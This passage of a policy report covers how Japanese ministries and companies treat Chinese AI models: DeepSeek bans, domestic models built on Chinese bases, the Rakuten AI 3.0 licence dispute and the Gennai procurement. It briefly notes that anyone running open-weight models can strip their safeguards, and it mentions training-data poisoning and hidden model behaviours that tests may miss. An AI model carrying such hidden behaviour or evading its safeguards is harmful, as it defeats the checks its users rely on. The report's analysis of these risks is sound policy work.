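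The check supports Habuka on bias. Namazu matched the Chinese position less often than Kimi in all three languages. In Japanese it did so 18.7% of the time, less than half of Kimi's 40.0% and close to the 16.8% average for all nine models. Sakana AI also reported that Namazu scored 56.3% on the company's own test of neutrality on contested political and historical questions, up from 34.1% for Kimi K2.6. Because Sakana AI has an interest in the results of its own test, Furuta makes a good point that someone outside the company has now measured the change in a different way. Namazu still took China's side more often than Claude or the newer Gemini. One company's success with 15 questions also doesn't show that every derived model has improved, or that DeepSeek's models would improve as much as Kimi did.

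There is no comparable evidence for safeguards. Neither the JIIA study nor Sakana AI's neutrality test measured jailbreaks or hijacking, and a company could make a model more neutral about the Senkakus without making it harder to hijack. Further training can also weaken safeguards. Nakamoto, who heads the Japanese firm VLC Security Lab, told Murata (2026), in *「どの国のモデルか」は本質ではない*, that anyone running an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, whatever country it comes from. Nakamoto considers Chinese models' protections against hacking looser than North American ones, but says their strength varies greatly among developers, models and versions. On that view, a ministry would learn more from testing the specific model it plans to use than from checking its country of origin.

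The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns in a joint report that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The committee has a reason to stress the danger, because it also wants the United States to build a competing open-weight model. Still, its warning is hard to refute, because no set of tests can rule out every hidden behaviour in any model, including American ones. A ministry can limit the damage by requiring an official's approval before the model sends messages or opens other systems. If the model only drafts text for an official to check, the remaining risk is the ordinary one of a bad draft.

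## What did Japanese companies and the state do about Chinese and domestic models?

Within a week of the February notice, some of Japan's largest companies had barred their staff from using DeepSeek's service. The Asia Business Daily's *Toyota and SoftBank Block DeepSeek as Japanese Companies Ban the AI Model* relayed a Kyodo News report of 12 February 2025 that Toyota had banned DeepSeek on information security grounds. SoftBank had restricted internal access and stopped employees from downloading the app to work devices, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries refused employees' requests to use it.

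Other companies gave Kyodo their reasons anonymously. A large housing company was worried about leaks and about DeepSeek training its models on company data. An executive at a materials company saw risks in DeepSeek that the Microsoft AI its staff already used did not have. Kyodo also found that many Japanese companies allow a few named American services and block everything else. Those companies would have blocked DeepSeek whatever country it came from, so the bans are weaker evidence of alarm about China than the headlines suggest. SoftBank also had a commercial reason to prefer a competitor. On 3 February it had announced a joint venture with OpenAI, in which it planned to invest $3 billion a year, according to *SoftBank suspends DeepSeek usage amid OpenAI collaboration*.

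In the CSIS paper, Habuka writes that Japan's private sector had "largely welcomed" DeepSeek because its models were capable, cheap and open-weight, and that many technology companies were already offering versions they had trained further.

A manufacturer could, without contradicting itself, block the DeepSeek app on every employee's laptop and let its engineers run DeepSeek's weights on an isolated machine, because the housing company's two worries apply only to the hosted service.

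### Japanese models with foreign foundations

Starting with a free model that already writes good Japanese saves most of the high cost of training a large model from scratch. The saving has also grown. Tanabe (2025), in *Six-Months After DeepSeek Shock, Will US Remain Dominant?*, found that open models became lighter, cheaper and more capable in the six months after DeepSeek's breakthrough.

Several well-known Japanese models therefore began as someone else's:

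| Japanese model | Developer | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | Rakuten | DeepSeek V3, by strong but indirect evidence |
| ABEJA-QwQ32b-Reasoning-Japanese | ABEJA | QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen family (China) |
| Namazu | Sakana AI | Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot AI (China) |
| GPT-OSS-Swallow-120B | The Swallow research project | gpt-oss, from OpenAI (United States) |
| PLaMo translation | Preferred Networks | None; trained in Japan from the start |

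The blog CodeNote's *Local LLM Development by Japanese Companies* counted more than 30 major Japanese models and variants by March 2026. That total does not show how many are built on Chinese base models, and the few models in the table are too small and too prominent a sample to estimate the share.

The state has helped pay for this kind of work. The economy ministry, METI, and its research funding agency, NEDO, run a programme called GENIAC, which mainly gives AI developers computing power. Recipients did not have to build their models from scratch. In one project, the Japanese AI company ABEJA is further training a language model with at most tens of billions of parameters. According to NEDO's outline, the aim is a model that can plan, use software tools and handle long documents on a company's own machines. At the launch of the programme's third round, according to METI, Nomura Research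 Institute described a plan to use several open-source models as bases for industry-specific models.

### The dispute over Rakuten AI 3.0

The online retailer Rakuten brought these arrangements to public attention, though not by choice. Rakuten (2025) announced in July 2025 that GENIAC had accepted it for the third round, with development to start in August. In December it unveiled Rakuten AI 3.0, which it called Japan's largest high-performance AI model, and Rakuten (2025) advertised cost reductions of up to 90% when the model powered its own services. Low cost had been the aim from the start. The Star's *Rakuten AI chief prioritises low costs over big tech* (2025) reported that Ting Cai, who leads Rakuten's AI team, was tasked with building systems for the company's many businesses at minimal cost.

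On 17 March 2026, Rakuten put the weights on Hugging Face, free for anyone to use. In the announcement, Rakuten (2026) acknowledged that GENIAC had paid part of the training cost. The company credited "the best from the open source community" and its own bilingual data, but did not name DeepSeek.

According to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, users who opened the model's files found the label "deepseek_v3" in its configuration file. On the model's information page, Rakuten (2026) lists 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token (a unit of text), and room for 128,000 tokens at a time. DeepSeek published the same three figures for V3.

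Taken alone, this shows only that Rakuten used DeepSeek's design. A company could copy the design and train its own weights from scratch, but Rakuten's handling of the licence makes that unlikely. The Taiwanese technology site KOCPC reports that Rakuten at first removed DeepSeek's MIT licence file and released the model under Apache 2.0. After criticism, it added a NOTICE file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright. KOCPC is openly hostile to Rakuten, and neither site is a strong source. But the NOTICE file is hard to explain unless Rakuten reused something of DeepSeek's, and the weights are the simplest candidate. Both sets of weights are public, so a researcher could largely settle the question by comparing them.

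If Rakuten did start from V3, the MIT licence allowed it to change the model and sell the result, provided that copies kept the copyright notice and the licence text. Rakuten left both out, which critics called "license laundering". KOCPC also complained that Rakuten had taken taxpayers' money without mentioning DeepSeek. The subsidy itself seems to have been in line with the programme's practice, given the projects at ABEJA and Nomura Research Institute. It is not clear whether Rakuten told METI which model it had started from.

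Because of this omission, a ministry that relied on Rakuten's announcement and information page would not have learned that the model was connected to DeepSeek, and the guideline's checklist might not have revealed it either.

In October 2025, while the project was under way, two Rakuten managers told a communications ministry panel on AI security that the company was not greatly concerned about attackers planting harmful examples in its training data, because its development process gave them no opening to do so (Saito and Hirate, 2025, *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について*). That may well be true of the data Rakuten added, but the company could not give the same assurance about the much larger body of text on which DeepSeek had trained V3.

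Apart from the NOTICE file, Rakuten does not seem to have replied directly to the criticism. Its closest response was an opinion that its chief executive, Hiroshi Mikitani, submitted to a Digital Agency council on 22 May 2026. Mikitani did not mention DeepSeek or the dispute. He asked the government to keep subsidising domestic AI that uses "global open-source models", and to buy it.

### What makes a model domestic?

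Mikitani's phrase "domestic AI" includes models with foreign foundations. Whether it should depends on what the word is for.

If "domestic" means that a Japanese company makes and supports the model, Rakuten AI 3.0 qualifies. That test is sensible for a government that wants Japanese firms to earn money and gain experience. If the aim is a model that is accurate on Japanese law, manners and history, the training data matters more, and further training on good Japanese text may be enough. After such training, the answers of Sakana AI's Namazu on disputes between Japan and China differed greatly from Kimi's.

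A government worried about what foreign developers might have put into a model needs a stricter test, which is whether the model was trained from scratch. Further training changes a model's behaviour but doesn't tell the Japanese developer what was in the original data. Even when a developer trains from scratch and so knows the data, outsiders learn little unless the developer publishes it.

When the Digital Agency invited Japanese firms to supply models for Gennai, it asked for language models "developed in Japan" by Japanese companies or research institutions, but did not define how much of the development had to take place there. Applicants had to explain why their model qualified.

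### The law, the plan and the money

The AI law that Prime Minister Ishiba promised during the argument over DeepSeek's Senkaku answer did not restrict Chinese models. Parliament passed it as the AI Promotion Act at the end of May 2025. The Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025) records that Ishiba attended an AI Strategy Council meeting about the new law on 2 June. The Act created a headquarters for AI policy under the prime minister and called for a national plan. It also lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give guidance, but sets no fines. These provisions were close to what a government study group had recommended before DeepSeek became famous, and Habuka found that the DeepSeek shock had little effect on the group's report.

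The cabinet adopted the AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. The plan addresses untrustworthy AI by having the government buy and use trustworthy AI. Ministries are to adopt AI before the rest of the country and, by buying it properly, help make the AI used across Japanese society more reliable and transparent. Four days earlier, Ishiba's successor, Sanae Takaichi, had given ministers seven instructions, which the Digital Agency reproduces in its May 2026 overview of Gennai. They included opening Gennai to more than 100,000 officials from May and developing a trustworthy Japanese foundation model for robots and other machines. Takaichi promised more than ¥1 trillion for AI measures for the time being. Gennai's share is ¥4.4 billion, from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025.

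### Which models does Gennai offer?

The large Gennai trial began in May 2026 and is meant to reach about 180,000 staff. Ministries joined in stages, and by 29 May about 100,000 officials could use the platform. The defence ministry and METI were among the ministries due to join from June.

At that point, officials could choose among four American models for ordinary chat: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Amazon's Nova Lite. An earlier trial inside the Digital Agency, from May to July 2025, had also included a search tool called Gemini Playground, which the Digital Agency (2026) listed among the ten most used applications. The May 2026 list of applications includes no Chinese model. Officials who already have Gennai have less reason to ask for DeepSeek's app, and this probably limits the app's use more than the duty to consult the National Cybersecurity Office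 does.

The first Japanese model, PLaMo translation from the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, arrived in December 2025. Digital minister Hisashi Matsumoto praised it for being developed entirely in Japan, from design to training, without a foreign base model. On the same day, 2 December, he opened the call for other Japanese models, which ran until the end of January.

The Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026) lists the conditions for selecting domestic models. A model had to run on the Government Cloud, the shared cloud service for ministries, and be secure enough for moderately sensitive documents. The developer had to supply the model's test results alongside those of leading foreign models, show that it had collected its training data lawfully, and provide the model free until March 2027.

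The agency then tested each applicant's model online with 50 questions, drawn at random so that companies received different sets, while its officials watched the answers appear. One sample question is about the main points of the 2018 "Tokyo Digital Security Treaty", which does not exist, to test whether the model will invent them. Others cover administrative law, prejudice and illegal drugs. Another category covers Japanese history and the government's official positions, where a model built on a Chinese one might show an inherited bias. However, the published sample from that category is about the Meiji Restoration of 1868, which is unlikely to reveal such a bias.

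None of the published conditions excluded a Chinese base model. Applicants had to state whether they had trained their model from scratch or used another one, a requirement beyond the guideline's ordinary checklist, but the instructions did not expressly ask them to name the other model or its country. The agency warned that it might reject applicants who fell short of its standards, so it could have turned down a Chinese-derived model without a rule against one.

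The results do not settle whether it would have. Minutes of an advisory board meeting on 10 March, the Digital Agency's *第3回先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード* (2026), put the number of successful companies at seven. In May the agency signed contracts with five:

- NTT Data, for tsuzumi 2
- SoftBank, for Sarashina3 mini
- NEC, for cotomi v3
- Fujitsu, for Takane 32B
- Preferred Networks, for PLaMo 2.0 Prime

Fujitsu built its Takane line with the Canadian company Cohere, using Cohere's technology as a base, so a foreign base was apparently no obstacle, though a Chinese one might have been. Rakuten is not on the list, but it may never have applied. Customer Cloud, a Tokyo company that announced its selection in March, calls itself an official partner of BytePlus, which belongs to ByteDance. It is missing from the May contracts, but the reason is unclear and the base of its model is unknown, so its case doesn't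 show whether a Chinese base was an obstacle.

The agency has gone on to test three of the five models, those from NTT Data, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks, on Sakura Cloud, the only Japanese-developed service in the Government Cloud. According to the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*, officials would choose between answers from different models without knowing which model wrote which. The agency scheduled these comparisons with Gennai's other models for September to November 2026, planned to publish a summary in the winter, and intends to start paying for the best Japanese models from April 2027. A blind comparison is a fair way to find out whether Japanese models are good enough for the work, but it doesn't show where a model came from. Officials have to establish that from paperwork, and Sekiguchi (2026), in *Japan government AI trial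 puts vendor know-how safeguards in focus*, noted in July that a model's development history was becoming part of the procurement process.

### Exclude, adapt or build

Washington has gone furthest towards excluding Chinese models, with an order that also covers products other companies have built from DeepSeek's technology. In Japan, Onodera's call to stop downloads and the company bans targeted the app. The economic security argument for going further is that a country should not base its public services on technology from a state that may become its adversary, particularly when no test can rule out hidden behaviour. But a Chinese company cannot take back weights that a Japanese company has already downloaded, so using them creates less dependence than using a cloud service or a parts supplier.

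If Japan banned models built on Chinese ones, it would lose Namazu and ABEJA's Qwen-based model, and very probably Rakuten AI 3.0. A ban would also be hard to enforce, since the public learned of Rakuten's base model from a line in a configuration file. The Swallow project's use of gpt-oss shows that developers could switch to an American base model, which would make a ban less damaging but leave Japan more reliant on the United States.

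Mikitani is the most prominent advocate of adapting foreign models. He argues that Japan needs domestic AI to avoid becoming an "AI colony", but that insisting on making every part at home would leave the country behind. In December 2025, two weeks before Rakuten unveiled its model, he asked the same council to support "sovereign AI". His company stands to gain from both requests. His argument is still reasonable, since a capable model adapted in Japan is more useful to most businesses than a weaker one made entirely there. Its weakness is that he requires the foreign model to raise no economic security or other security problem, but does not explain who would decide that or whether a DeepSeek model would pass. Companies that adapt Chinese models also depend on Chinese developers continuing to release their best models for free.

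Sadao Kurohashi, director of the National Institute of Informatics, argues for building models from scratch. His institute leads LLM-jp, a project that publishes its models, training data and methods. In *「生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発拠点形成事業」令和7年度実績報告*, Kurohashi (2026) describes the purpose as understanding how language models work and training people who can build them, so that Japan can develop and use AI on its own terms. DeepSeek's weights do not serve this purpose, because researchers cannot use them to trace an odd answer to the training text that caused it.

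Training a model from scratch requires money and staff, and probably means weaker performance. Kurohashi's centre had 149 members in July 2026, including 60 research assistants. One of its larger models has 172 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Rakuten AI 3.0, though size is only a rough guide to ability. At the March advisory board meeting, board member Torisawa said that few companies develop Japanese language models at all. If the government bought only models trained from scratch, it would have very few to choose from.

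For now the government is keeping several suppliers. A policy text from the communications ministry defines "AI sovereignty" as autonomy, the ability to replace one model with another, and the ability to withstand being cut off. In fiscal 2026 the Digital Agency is to compare models in Gennai, including for bias towards particular values. In fiscal 2027 it is to develop a system that chooses between Japanese and foreign models for each task and can switch if a supplier fails or withdraws. This would protect ministries if an American or Chinese supplier withdrew. The plans do not specify whether a Japanese developer's model may compete for the work if it was built on a Chinese one.
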